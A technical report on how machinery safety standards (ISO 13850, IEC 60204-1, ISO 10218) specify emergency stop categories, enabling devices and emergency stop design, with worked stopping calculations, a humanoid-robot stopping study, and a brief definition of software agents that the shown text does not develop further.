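# Emergency stop categories and three-position enabling devices: how machinery standards specify them and what carries over to software agents

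## The standards, the hazards they address and the terms they use

International standards set out how the controls for stopping dangerous machines must behave. An emergency stop is a function that a person starts with a single action, usually by pressing a button, to end or avert an emergency. A three-position enabling device is a hand-held switch that permits motion only while a person holds it in its middle position; releasing it or squeezing it hard stops the machine. Robot cells can have both an emergency stop and an enabling device.

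### A technician inside the fence

A technician has to teach a welding robot a new path. During production nobody goes inside the robot's fence, and opening the gate stops the robot. For teaching she needs to see the tip of the torch, so she switches the robot to manual mode, walks in and steers the arm from point to point with a teach pendant (a portable control unit), storing each position. The arm moves at 250 mm/s at most, which is slow enough for a person to avoid hazardous contact, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) manual for its inspectors. She holds the enabling device, which manufacturers often build into the pendant, in one hand. An emergency stop button is within reach.

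The enabling device works without a decision from the operator holding the pendant. If the arm swings the wrong way and she drops the pendant or clenches her fist in fright, the robot stops, and so does any other equipment that the installer has connected to the device. The emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and presses the button, but anyone nearby can use it in every operating mode, and it normally stops the whole machine. For example, a colleague outside the fence can press it if he sees a conveyor catch her sleeve.

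She depends on both because the fence no longer protects her, and some of the safeguards used in automatic operation may be inactive in manual mode. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan, without giving figures, in which many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than normal operation. In one of OSHA's examples, a robot worked as its installers intended but made a move that the person programming it did not expect, and struck them. OSHA lists the lack of a pendant with an enabling device as a possible cause. Workers can also confuse directions, for example when they command an arm that hangs from above to move left and it goes right.

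The obvious danger in such a cell is being struck or crushed. A person could also be hit by a workpiece flying out of a failed gripper, get an electric shock, or be caught under a hydraulic arm that sinks when its line loses pressure. This last hazard complicates the design of a stop, because removing energy from a machine can itself hurt people.

### How the standards fit together

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sorts its machinery safety standards into types A, B and C. Type A standards give concepts and design principles for all machinery. The relevant one here is ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction. Type B standards cover one safety aspect, such as noise or safety distances, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. The emergency stop has its own type B standard, ISO 13850, whose current text is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). It applies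 to every machine except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

Type C standards set detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines. The type C standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has two parts. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot alone and treats it as an incomplete machine, which makes sense because the arm has no tool or job yet. It excludes medical, military and consumer robots, as well as service robots in places open to the public. Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell around it, including the arm with its torch or gripper, the workpiece and the safeguards. The arm's manufacturer works mainly from part 1, while the integrator, the firm that turns the arm into a working installation, works mainly from part 2.

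A type C standard takes precedence where it differs from a type A or type B standard. An engineer working on a robot cell therefore starts with ISO 10218 and uses ISO 13850 for anything ISO 10218 doesn't specify. If a machine has no type C standard, the engineer has only the type A and type B standards to work from.

ISO 13850 applies to machinery whatever type of energy it uses, including compressed air, hydraulics and electricity. For electrical equipment, it refers to IEC 60204-1, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The sixth edition of that standard, *Safety of machinery* (2016), covers a machine's electrical equipment from the point where the supply connects, and has clauses on stop categories, emergency stop devices and enabling devices. The IEC amended it in 2021.

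ISO 13850 lists the 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1 among its normative references, and only the cited edition of a dated reference applies. A designer who follows the reference exactly will therefore use a superseded edition. The 2016 edition reorganised the clause on control functions and added requirements on the emergency stop and on safe torque off, a drive function that prevents a motor from producing torque. It is sensible to use the 2016 edition with its amendment and to record that choice.

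### Legal status and dates

None of these standards is a law. In the European Union, however, once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a machine built to that standard is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements it covers.

On 7 September 2026, the European Commission added both parts of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 to the list for the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the ISO committee for robotics, recounts in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that an unresolved copyright question, raised by a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, had put the listing in doubt.

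The listing gives the robot standards only about four and a half months of presumed conformity under the Directive. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027, and the European Commission's decision repeals the whole list from the same day. For machines that reach the market from then on, manufacturers need a reference published under the Regulation, and the old reference may not carry over.

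The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 is still in force, though a revision is possible. ISO reviews the standard every five years. It confirmed the 2015 text on 10 December 2020 and began the next review on 15 October 2025. By June 2026 ISO had moved the standard to the stage that marks the close of a review, but its list showed no outcome.

The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 still applies because two drafts of its successor failed, the first in the European vote and the second in both the European and the international votes, according to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026). One objection, from the French labour ministry, was that a diagram in the draft let designers use the concept of "tolerable risk" to leave the risk reduction process early. The third draft keeps the diagram unchanged, according to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, and adds "unintended self-developing behaviour"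 of artificial intelligence to the machine states that a designer must consider. National bodies had until 14 September 2026 to vote on this draft, according to the timetable in ISO (2026).

Readers in the United States will find references to older editions, because OSHA's chapter relies on a 2012 American standard that adopts the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. The difference is small on the points in the scene above, since the 2025 edition keeps the 250 mm/s limit for reduced speed.

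### Where the emergency stop stands in risk reduction

ISO 12100 prescribes an order for reducing risk. The designer first tries to remove the hazard through the design, for instance with a weaker motor or a gap too wide to trap a hand. The designer then adds safeguards, such as fences, interlocked gates and light curtains, against hazards that the design could not remove. Information for use comes last, in the form of warnings, signs and instructions about the remaining risk. Each step depends more on the behaviour of the person at the machine. OSHA explains that this order puts most of the burden on the manufacturer and the integrator, and leaves the employer with training, supervision, safe working procedures and protective equipment.

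ISO 13850 classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure", which is not one of the three steps, and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguards or other safety functions. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 treats such measures alongside safeguards, in the second step. The new draft, as quoted by IBF Solutions, defines them more loosely as measures that designers use together with safe design, safeguarding or information to enhance risk reduction. Under either wording, a designer who fits only an emergency stop has not reduced the risk in the way the standard requires.

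An emergency stop does nothing until a person has seen the danger, understood it and pressed the button, and by then the harm may already have happened. A light curtain, by contrast, reacts to an arm that reaches through it whether or not anybody is paying attention.

The 2025 robot standard makes the emergency stop mandatory, even though it is a complementary measure, but accepts a lower grade of reliability for it. Performance levels run from a to e, with e the highest. According to IBF Solutions, the defaults in part 2 are c for the emergency stop and d for both the protective stop and the enabling function. Designers may depart from these defaults if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. The ranking is reasonable as long as the fence and the gate protect people, but in a cell where people relied on the button in practice, the emergency stop should rank higher than the protective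 stop.

According to a note in ISO 13850, the emergency stop is also not a means of preventing unexpected start-up. In another accident that OSHA describes, a maintenance worker was servicing a robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. Workers doing such maintenance protect themselves by lockout, which means isolating the energy supply and locking the isolator so that nobody else can restore the supply. Pressing the emergency stop is not a substitute, because anyone who walks past can release the button.

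### Terms

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or a charged capacitor. It becomes an *emergency situation* when somebody urgently needs to end or avert it. This can happen after a fault, or during normal operation if a person steps into the wrong place.

ISO 13850 uses ISO 12100's definition of a *safety function*: a function "whose failure can result in an immediate increase of risk(s)". The gate switch on the robot's fence performs a safety function, but the counter that tallies finished parts does not, even if its failure disrupts production.

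In this report, a *machine actuator* is a part that moves the machine, such as a motor, a solenoid, or a pneumatic or hydraulic cylinder. The electrical standards also use "actuator" for the part of a switch that a person presses, such as the head of an emergency stop button.

The *safe state* is the condition in which the system no longer creates the hazard in question, so a machine's safe state depends on which hazard is meant. An electric arm at rest with its power off is safe if the hazard is being struck by the arm, but the same condition may be dangerous for someone standing under a load that only a powered gripper holds.

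That leaves the stops themselves, which differ in what starts them and in what they are for.

| Stop | What starts it | What it does | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | An operator, in the ordinary course of work | Brings the machine to rest without creating a new hazard | The shift ends |
| Protective stop | A safeguard | Ends the hazardous functions that the safeguard covers | Someone opens the gate, or the technician lets go of the enabling device |
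| Emergency stop | A single action by a person | Ends all hazardous functions within the reach of the device | A colleague presses the button |

When a technician lets go of the enabling device, the resulting stop counts as a protective stop, even though she caused it. It occurs because a safeguard detects that she is no longer holding the switch in its middle position, not because she has declared an emergency.

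The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 newly requires a safety function for the normal stop. The stop itself has to be safe, for example by not releasing the load. According to IBF Solutions, the requirement is also meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Operators who have no other quick way to halt a robot will press the emergency button at the end of every shift.

The standards define stop categories 0, 1 and 2 to specify how a stop works, which its purpose alone does not determine. The categories differ in whether and when the stop removes power from the machine actuators.

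A *software agent* is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that has no machine actuators and pursues a task by calling *tools*. Tools are functions that let it run a command, send a message or change a database record. Other systems accept these calls because the agent presents *credentials*, such as passwords, keys or access tokens, which also determine what it may do. Credentials stay valid until they expire or somebody revokes them, even if the program that used them has stopped.

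## Choosing a stop category for a machine

The stop categories define a designer's options for what happens to a machine's power during a stop. Cutting the power at once is simple, but the machine may coast for over a minute or drop what it is holding. Leaving it on lets the motor brake and hold, but anyone near the machine depends on the electronics that control the motor.

### The three categories

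Clause 9.2.2 of IEC 60204-1 contains the definitions. In IEC's *BS EN 60204-1* (2018), the British edition of the 2016 text, they amount to this:

- Stop category 0: power to the machine actuators goes off immediately.
- Stop category 1: the actuators keep their power until they have brought the machine to rest, and then lose it.
- Stop category 2: the actuators bring the machine to rest and power remains available to them.

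The IEC calls a category 0 stop uncontrolled and category 1 and 2 stops controlled. A stop is controlled if the actuators keep their electrical power while the machine slows down, as Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains. An uncontrolled stop can be the faster option if the machine has a strong mechanical brake that stops it sooner than its motor could.

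The stop category numbers are not a safety ranking. ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related control systems, uses categories B and 1 to 4 to classify the structure and redundancy of a safety circuit. Those categories are unrelated to the stop categories, so a Category 4 circuit can carry out a category 0 stop.

According to a note in the clause, it can be enough to remove the power that generates torque or force without disconnecting the supply, for instance by disengaging a clutch or blocking a drive electronically. A stop may also have to end hazards other than motion. In the technician's welding cell, a stationary arm is still dangerous while its arc is burning.

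### From contactors to monitored standstill

The traditional hardware for category 0 is the contactor, a heavy-duty switch that a small coil holds closed against a spring. Pressing the emergency stop button interrupts the coil current, the spring opens the contacts and the motor loses its supply. A broken wire in the coil circuit also stops the machine, instead of disabling the emergency stop. The main danger is that the contacts weld together, so designers put two contactors in series and have the control system check that both have opened before it allows a restart.

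Contactors suit motors that run directly from the mains. Many machines, however, have a variable-speed drive between the mains and the motor. If a contactor opens on the supply side of the drive, energy stored in the drive's capacitors can keep the motor turning for a short time.

Safe torque off (STO) avoids this problem by acting inside the drive. To turn a motor, the drive switches transistors thousands of times a second in a pattern that produces a rotating magnetic field. STO blocks the switching signals, usually through two independent channels. Without the pattern, the motor cannot produce continuous torque, even though the capacitors are still charged. The drive manufacturer SEW-EURODRIVE matches STO to stop category 0 in its *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*.

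STO does not isolate the motor, so the motor's terminals may still carry a dangerous voltage. An electrician has to open and lock the isolator before touching them. For emergencies that involve electric shock, the IEC describes a separate function called emergency switching off. It disconnects the incoming supply with electromechanical switches, which causes a category 0 stop of every actuator on that supply. If a machine cannot tolerate that stop, the designer may have to protect people from live parts in another way so that emergency switching off is not needed.

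In safe stop 1 (SS1), the drive slows the motor along a ramp before STO. In the timed version, SS1-t, a safety timer starts with the stop command and triggers STO when it runs out, regardless of the motor's speed. In the ramp-monitored version, SS1-r, a safety circuit compares the measured speed with a falling limit and triggers STO when the motor has stopped, or earlier if the speed exceeds the limit. SEW-EURODRIVE assigns both versions to category 1.

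Safe stop 2 (SS2) implements category 2. The drive brakes the motor and then holds it in position under power, while a safety circuit monitors the standstill. If the motor leaves a permitted window, the circuit triggers STO. The machine keeps its exact position and can resume quickly, which is useful for a robot that pauses whenever somebody loads a part. That person relies on the monitoring to stop the arm if the drive faults, but the arm can still move through the window and slightly beyond it before STO removes the torque.

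### A spindle with and without braking

The spindle of a lathe shows how much the braking phase can matter. Suppose that the spindle, chuck and workpiece together have a moment of inertia I of 0.5 kg·m² and turn at 3,000 rpm, which is an angular speed ω of 314 rad/s. They store

E = ½ I ω² = ½ × 0.5 × 314² ≈ 24,700 J,

or 24.7 kJ, roughly the energy of a one-tonne car at 25 km/h. Under a constant torque T, the time to standstill is

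t = I ω / T.

In a category 0 stop without a brake, only friction slows the spindle. With 2 N·m of friction it coasts for 157 / 2 ≈ 79 s and makes almost 2,000 more revolutions. If the drive brakes with 50 N·m, the spindle stops in 157 / 50 ≈ 3.1 s, after about 79 revolutions. (Friction shortens this by another tenth of a second, which the calculation leaves out.)

For someone whose sleeve has caught in the chuck, a 3.1 s stop is already too long, but a 79 s stop is far worse. In ordinary work, a guard that stays locked until the spindle has stopped would also make the operator wait well over a minute at every 79 s stop, which is a strong incentive to defeat the lock.

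The drive has to get rid of the energy it takes from the spindle. At the start of the stop it absorbs 50 × 314 ≈ 15,700 W, and by the end almost all of the 24.7 kJ has turned into heat in a braking resistor or gone back into the mains. A burnt-out braking resistor is not noticeable while the spindle runs at constant speed.

### If the braking fails

Suppose the designer chooses SS1-t and sets the timer to 3.5 s, slightly more than the calculated stopping time. If the resistor is broken, the drive's internal voltage rises when it starts to brake, and the drive shuts down to protect itself. After 3.5 s the timer triggers STO as intended, but the spindle is still turning at nearly 2,900 rpm. It will coast for another 75 s, because STO stops the motor from adding energy but does not brake the spindle.

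The same thing can happen without any fault. If an operator fits a workpiece that doubles the inertia, the spindle slows at half the rate. It is still turning at about 1,330 rpm when the timer runs out, and it then coasts for some 70 s. A guard should therefore unlock only on a signal that the spindle has stopped, never because the timer has run out.

A drive that accelerates the spindle instead of braking it is even more dangerous. With 50 N·m in the wrong direction and 2 N·m of friction, the speed rises by 96 rad/s every second. After 3.5 s the spindle would reach about 6,200 rpm, with more than four times its original energy, unless the motor reached its limits or the chuck burst first. If a ramp monitor cut the torque after 0.1 s, the speed would peak just below 3,100 rpm.

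Ramp monitoring is therefore worth having wherever a faulty drive could make the situation worse during the delay. However, neither ramp monitoring nor a timer can slow a coasting spindle. Once the drive has failed, that takes a mechanical brake.

### Why an emergency stop ends with the power off

The IEC permits categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop and leaves the choice to the risk assessment. Hazardous motion has to stop as quickly as practicable without creating other hazards. For the spindle, this requirement favors category 1, or category 0 with a brake.

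Category 2 is unsuitable for an emergency stop because it leaves the motors powered. After an emergency stop, people reach into the machine to free a colleague or clear a jam, often in a hurry and without isolating the supply. A fault in a drive can then move the machine while their hands are in it. Once the torque is off, no error in the control software can produce movement.

Suppliers often present this as an absolute prohibition. The sensor manufacturer wenglor says in its glossary entry *Stop Category* that designers may not use category 2 for a shutdown in the event of danger and should use it only to change the operating mode. IEC 60204-1 is less strict on both points. It allows category 2 for stop functions other than the emergency stop wherever the risk assessment and the machine's function call for it, and it has an exception even for the emergency stop.

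The exception applies if cutting the power would create additional risks. The machine may then make a controlled stop and keep its actuators powered, provided that the control system monitors the standstill. If the standstill fails, the power must be cut "without creating a hazardous situation". This is difficult because the exception only covers machines for which cutting the power is risky. A hoist could meet the condition with a brake that closes as soon as the monitor detects movement.

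### The case for category 0

Category 0 should be the starting point because it depends on the fewest working parts. It needs the button, the logic behind it and something that removes the torque. A category 1 stop also needs the drive's processor and transistors, the braking resistor, often a speed sensor, and ramp settings that match the load. In a timed SS1, usually only the timer and STO are safety-rated, while the drive's ordinary software controls the ramp. In that case, the designer can count on the power going off but not on the braking, and a faulty drive still has power until the timer runs out.

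A machine can still brake during a category 0 stop. A spring-applied brake, which an electromagnet holds open during operation, closes when the power goes off. Such a brake with a torque of 50 N·m would stop the spindle in the same 3.1 s without the drive. However, every stop at full speed puts 24.7 kJ into the brake lining and wears it, and a brake meant for holding a stationary load may not withstand many such stops. One compromise is to use the drive for braking in normal stops and keep the mechanical brake for emergencies and failures.

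Any machine has to cope with a sudden loss of power, because the mains can fail and, as the IEC notes, operating the machine's main disconnecting switch also produces a category 0 stop. If a designer rejects category 0 because the machine would drop its load, the machine still needs a way to hold the load during a power cut.

### When removing power is the hazard

Take a vertical axis, such as a tool slide that an electric motor holds up against gravity. When STO removes the torque, a spring-applied brake has to take over, but the brake needs time to close. If that takes 0.1 s and nothing else supports the slide, it falls freely for

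d = ½ g t² = ½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.05 m,

or about 5 cm. By then it is moving at nearly 1 m/s, and the brake still has to stop it. A brake that can hold twice the weight of the slide needs another 5 cm to do so, which makes 10 cm in total and is enough to crush a hand. The free fall grows with the square of the delay, so a brake that takes 0.2 s to close lets the slide drop by 20 cm before it acts at all.

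A category 1 stop prevents the drop if its steps happen in the right order. The motor brings the slide to rest and holds it there, the control system commands the brake to close, and STO follows only after the brake has had time to engage. In a power cut, the motor cannot hold the slide while the brake engages, so the slide can still drop. If a drop of 10 cm could hurt somebody, the slide also needs a faster brake, a counterweight or a mechanical prop.

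Disconnecting the supply to a pneumatic or hydraulic machine does not remove the energy already stored in it. OSHA lists springs, pressurised cylinders and capacitors among the parts of a robot that can store energy, and considers electric robots safer and faster to stop in an emergency than pneumatic or hydraulic ones.

Some parts of a machine may need to stay powered during an emergency stop. On a surface grinder, an electromagnetic chuck holds the workpiece under the grinding wheel. If the emergency stop cut power to both the chuck and the wheel motor, the wheel would still be coasting and could throw the loose workpiece. Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop must not impair other safety functions, and ISO names magnetic chucks and braking devices as equipment that may have to keep running for this reason. ISO (1996) already gave this advice in almost the same words.

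A category 0 stop can leave the magnet on, at least on a plain reading of the definition. Category 0 removes power from machine actuators, and a magnet that only holds a workpiece is not an actuator because it moves nothing. Putting a single contactor ahead of the whole machine would be a mistake, because it would also cut power to the magnet. The designer can guard against power cuts with a battery or a permanent-magnet chuck that needs current only to release the workpiece.

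Some plants have to shut down in a particular order. In a line that draws plastic film over dozens of driven rolls, if all the rolls lost power together, the heavy ones would coast for longer than the light ones, and the film would tear or wrap around a roll. The drives should therefore slow down in step and lose power only when the whole line is at rest. In a paint shop, the extraction fan may have to keep running after the robot has stopped, so that solvent vapour does not build up. ISO 13850 allows both, because the "appropriate manner" of stopping that it requires can include a chosen deceleration rate and a predetermined shutdown sequence. The standard also allows an emergency stop to start a movement, such as a reversal that opens a pair of rollers to free a hand, but sets no requirements for such movements.

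### A humanoid robot that needs power to stand

A robot walking on two legs cannot rest without power, unlike the slide and the grinder, which can once a brake has closed or a permanent magnet has taken hold. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), all of Siemens, studied how this affects stopping a humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They used a Unitree G1, which is commercially available.

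Ding and colleagues argue that the standards for machine control assume machines are fail-passive, meaning that a machine reaches its safe state by losing energy. A two-legged walking robot that loses energy falls over, possibly onto somebody. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which its control software has to maintain continuously. They call the resulting obstacle to certification the "fail-passive gap".

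To find the gap, they built everything around the robot from conventional safety components. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain monitored the open side. If anything interrupted the curtain or somebody pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop message to the robot over wireless PROFIsafe, a protocol that detects lost, late or corrupted messages. A program on the robot's own computer received the message and commanded the walking software to halt in a balanced stance. The robot then stood still until an operator acknowledged the stop. The cell had no contactor or relay to cut the robot's power, because the robot would have fallen without it.

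| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes the signal on | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Message crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Measured and configured |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured on video |

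Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 s, nearly all of it the robot's own stopping time. That figure matches the total calculated with the ordinary wireless delay of 39 ms. If the message is lost, the robot reacts only when a watchdog timer expires, which can take up to 192 ms, and the total rises to about 1.27 s. A designer should use the longer figure. In 1.27 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed assumed in the standard on positioning safeguards, covers 2 m, which is more than the width of the cell.

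The trials by Ding and colleagues also support the longer figure. They interrupted communication by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, disconnecting its cable or stopping the safety controller, and ran three trials of each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 s. A wireless control system needs this reaction because the IEC requires an automatic stop once a machine has been out of contact for longer than the limit set in the risk assessment. Twelve successes are weak evidence of reliability, though, because even if the trials were independent, a robot that fell in one stop out of five would have a 7% chance of staying upright in all twelve. Ding and colleagues leave the reliability figures and the stopping distances at different speeds to a later study.

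An abrupt stop can disturb a humanoid robot more than its balance control can correct, so the protective stop itself can cause a fall. The robot can stop quickly when both feet are on the ground, but in the middle of a step it first has to put its foot down in the right place. Even after it has stopped, a software fault, a failed sensor or a push could topple it, whereas a robot arm with closed brakes stays where it is without energy or computation.

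For comparison, Ding and colleagues used one of Siemens's published emergency stop circuits, which reaches performance level (PL) e. Two monitored contactors carry out its final step, and an engineer can calculate their failure rate from the manufacturer's data. In the humanoid cell, the wireless link, the program on the robot and the balancing software replace the contactors, and nobody has established a failure rate for that combination. The usual methods can be applied to the detection and decision stages, so only the robot's reaction lacks a failure rate.

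Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim PL e, or the comparable SIL 3, for the complete system. They give no failure rate for the robot's reaction, and they treat the receiving program as uncertified because the robot's computer is not safety-rated. The robot could also stop for obstacles its own laser scanner detected, but they leave that function out of the safety argument. Until somebody closes the gap, they suggest limiting the walking speed and the number of stop commands, and treating a failure of the balancing software as a fall hazard that needs physical protection.

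They write that the halt only "tentatively" resembles category 1, because a firm classification would require knowing whether and when the robot's power finally goes off. The IEC's definitions point to category 2, since the robot needs power for as long as it stands. A category 2 emergency stop would have to rely on the IEC's exception, but the robot cannot meet the exception's last condition, because removing power once it starts to topple ensures that it falls. A humanoid could make a true category 1 stop by kneeling or lying down before its power went off, but this would take longer, and the robot would be moving near people in the meantime.

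### A standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard covers these machines. When ISO received the proposal for one, ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excluded balancing robots, ISO 10218 did not cover the risks of mobile robots, and ISO 13482 did not apply to industrial sites. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which it defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft therefore starts from the problem that Ding and colleagues describe.

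In June 2025 the ISO text was still a working draft. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, and ISO had opened a consultation on it. DIN, the German standards institute, began a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard in Germany and Europe. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on the standard follows a three-year timeline from July 2025. On that schedule the standard would appear in mid-2028. It covers only the robot, and a second part on integrating such robots into a workplace is to follow.

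A draft guideline from China's industry ministry calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). In June 2026 the ministry also helped launch an initiative that aims for regular use in representative settings by the end of the year and for the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 units. Many humanoids will probably be at work before an international standard specifies how they should stop.

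### How robot arms assign categories to their stops

Fixed-base robot arms can use all three stop categories, and manufacturers assign them differently. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) compared three arms while testing a padded, touch-sensitive cover that triggers a stop on contact. Two of the arms, the UR10e from Universal Robots and the LBR iiwa from KUKA, can work next to people without a fence. The third, KUKA's Cybertech, is a conventional industrial robot that weighs about 255 kg.

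| Type of stop | UR10e | KUKA LBR iiwa | KUKA Cybertech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | After an internal fault or a violated safety limit | Available to the cover | Present, but not available to the cover |
| Category 1 | None listed | Available to the cover | Present, but not available to the cover |
| Category 1 on the programmed path | Emergency stop | Available to the cover | Available to the cover |
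| Category 2 | Safeguard stop | None listed | Available to the cover |

When a safeguard trips on the UR10e, the arm makes a category 2 stop and can resume quickly. When a person presses the emergency stop, the arm makes a category 1 stop, braking under control and then losing power. Category 0 is for when the controller has detected a fault or the arm has exceeded a limit, because it would be unwise to rely on the same controller for a careful stop.

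The IEC does not list the path-maintaining stop separately, and it counts as a form of category 1. In a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as hard as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path and hit a fixture or a person beside it. An arm that brakes along its path moves only where the designer expected, although it may take longer to stop.

A category also does not specify how long the stop takes. On the UR10e, the loosest safety preset allows 1 s and 2 m for stopping, while the second strictest allows 300 ms and 0.3 m. Svarny and colleagues caution that stops on real robots do not exactly match the standard's categories. In their 2,250 collision measurements, the choice of stop, the speed, the direction and the robot's own collision detection all affected the force on the measuring device after the impact. They conclude that designers have to measure the forces on the actual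 installation, so knowing the category from a data sheet is not enough.

### Five questions for choosing a category

The designer should answer these questions separately for each stop function, starting from category 0 and giving a reason for any departure from it.

1. What falls, flies off or tips over if the power goes off now? If something does, look first for a remedy that works without power, such as a faster brake, a counterweight or a permanent magnet. The machine needs one for power cuts in any case, and with it category 0 may be acceptable after all.

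2. How long does the machine keep moving without power, and could somebody reach it before it stops? The calculation should assume the highest speed and the heaviest load. If the machine coasts for too long, the designer can add a mechanical brake and stay with category 0, or let the drive do the braking in category 1.

3. What happens if the drive fails to brake? A timed stop is adequate if a locked guard keeps people away until the machine is at rest. If a faulty drive could make the motion worse during the delay, the ramp needs monitoring. If people could reach the machine while it coasts, it needs a mechanical brake as a backup.

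4. Can the machine stay at rest without power? If it can, an emergency stop should end with the power off, while a protective or normal stop may use category 2 if a quick restart or an exact position matters. If it cannot, the emergency stop has to meet the IEC's exception, including a safe way to remove power when the standstill fails. Where no such way exists, as with a standing humanoid, people have to stay out of reach.

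5. Which other equipment has to stay on, switch off or stop in a certain order? A magnetic chuck may have to stay on and a welding arc has to go out, while linked drives may have to slow down together. The designer should settle this before drawing the circuit, because one contactor ahead of the whole machine switches everything off at the same moment.

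## Designing the emergency stop function

The stop category determines what happens to a machine's power. The designer still has to decide how a person triggers the stop, how much of the installation it covers and what has to happen before the machine can run again. Clause 4 of ISO 13850 sets the requirements for these decisions. Most of them make sense if you picture the person at the button, who is frightened, may never have worked on this machine and has very little time.

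### From the press to standstill

ISO requires that a single human action start the emergency stop. A hinged cover over the button breaks this rule, because the person has to lift the cover before pressing. A touchscreen that asks for confirmation breaks it too.

The emergency stop function has to be available at all times. Leuze's *E-Stop*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety sensors, interprets this as every phase of the machine's life, every operating mode and every use. Gaps are more likely outside automatic operation. For example, an industrial mixer may have a cleaning mode in which a separate controller turns the paddles. If nobody connected the emergency stop to that controller, it won't stop the paddles during cleaning, when people are closest to them.

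The emergency stop must also override all other functions in every mode. A lathe that finishes its current cut before responding to the button fails this requirement. However, the emergency stop must not impair other protective functions. ISO gives the release of trapped people and fire suppression as examples. Suppose the gate of a robot cell has a lock that needs power to open and shares a circuit with the motors. Pressing the button then stops the robot but also locks in any technician inside the cell. If the lock instead opens whenever power fails, people can walk in during a power cut while the tool is still coasting. An escape handle on the inside of the gate that opens the lock mechanically avoids both problems.

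Once someone presses the emergency stop button, the machine must come to rest without further intervention. This rules out a brake that grips only while the button is held down, and a hoist whose operator has to press the button and then pull a lever. The person who pressed the button may need both hands to free a colleague, or may be caught in the machine.

### Pressing without weighing the consequences

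Under clause 4.1.1.6, the designer must ensure that the decision to press the emergency stop "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". Meeting this requirement probably takes the designer more work than meeting any other in the standard.

Someone who sees a sleeve disappearing between two rollers has to judge whether there is a danger, because the emergency stop exists for dangers that no safeguard has caught. To predict what will happen if the machine stops now, they would also have to know the state of the machine, how its brakes and grippers behave without power, and what the neighbouring machines will do. Nobody can work that out in a second. The designer has the drawings and several months, and can test the answer, so clause 4.1.1.6 makes the consequences of stopping the designer's responsibility.

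| What a person might wonder at the button | What the designer settles beforehand |
|---|---|
| Will the robot drop what it is holding? | The gripper holds its load without power |
| Will the next machine push material into the stopped one? | The two machines exchange stop signals |
| Will my colleague be locked in? | The gate opens by hand from the inside |
| Is this the right button? | The button stops everything in view, or a pictogram shows what it stops |
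| Will I ruin the batch? | The machine can resume, or management has accepted the loss |

A sign beside the button that reads "Do not press while the furnace door is open" violates the clause. Even if the hazard is real, the designer has left the operator to remember it in an emergency. The designer should instead check what a press would do in every state the machine can be in, including each mode, the highest speed, the heaviest load and the middle of a transfer between stations. A button that is safe to press in only nineteen of twenty states does not meet the requirement, because the person pressing it does not know which state the machine is in.

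The last row of the table is partly a matter for management. The clause covers effects in general, including lost production. An operator whose supervisor complained about the last scrapped batch will hesitate to use the emergency stop, even if the brakes work well.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies assign the power to halt dangerous activities, describes chemical plants where an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. US federal rules therefore assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". In California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown over a process safety hazard, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. Under such rules, the operator has to weigh the consequences of stopping. A machine designer can usually remove the need for that judgment by having the controller run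 a fixed shutdown sequence after a single press, as on the film line that has to slow down in step.

### Staying stopped

An emergency stop must stay in effect until someone resets it by hand. ISO made manual reset compulsory in the 2006 edition, together with mechanical latching, which keeps the button pushed in after it is released. If the button sprang back, the machine could accept a start command a moment after the press, while someone's sleeve was still caught between the rollers. The latch also shows which button was pressed, which helps on a line with twenty of them. Leuze adds that the contacts must be positive opening, meaning that the force of the hand separates them through a rigid link, even if they have welded together.

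While the emergency stop is in effect, no start command may affect the operations it stopped. The reset must be a deliberate act, normally twisting or pulling the latched button, and it must not start the machine. A conveyor with an ordinary on/off switch can easily violate this last requirement. If someone presses the emergency stop while the switch is at "on" and a colleague releases the button an hour later, the circuit closes and the belt moves. The remedy is a start button and a controller that accepts only a press that begins after the reset.

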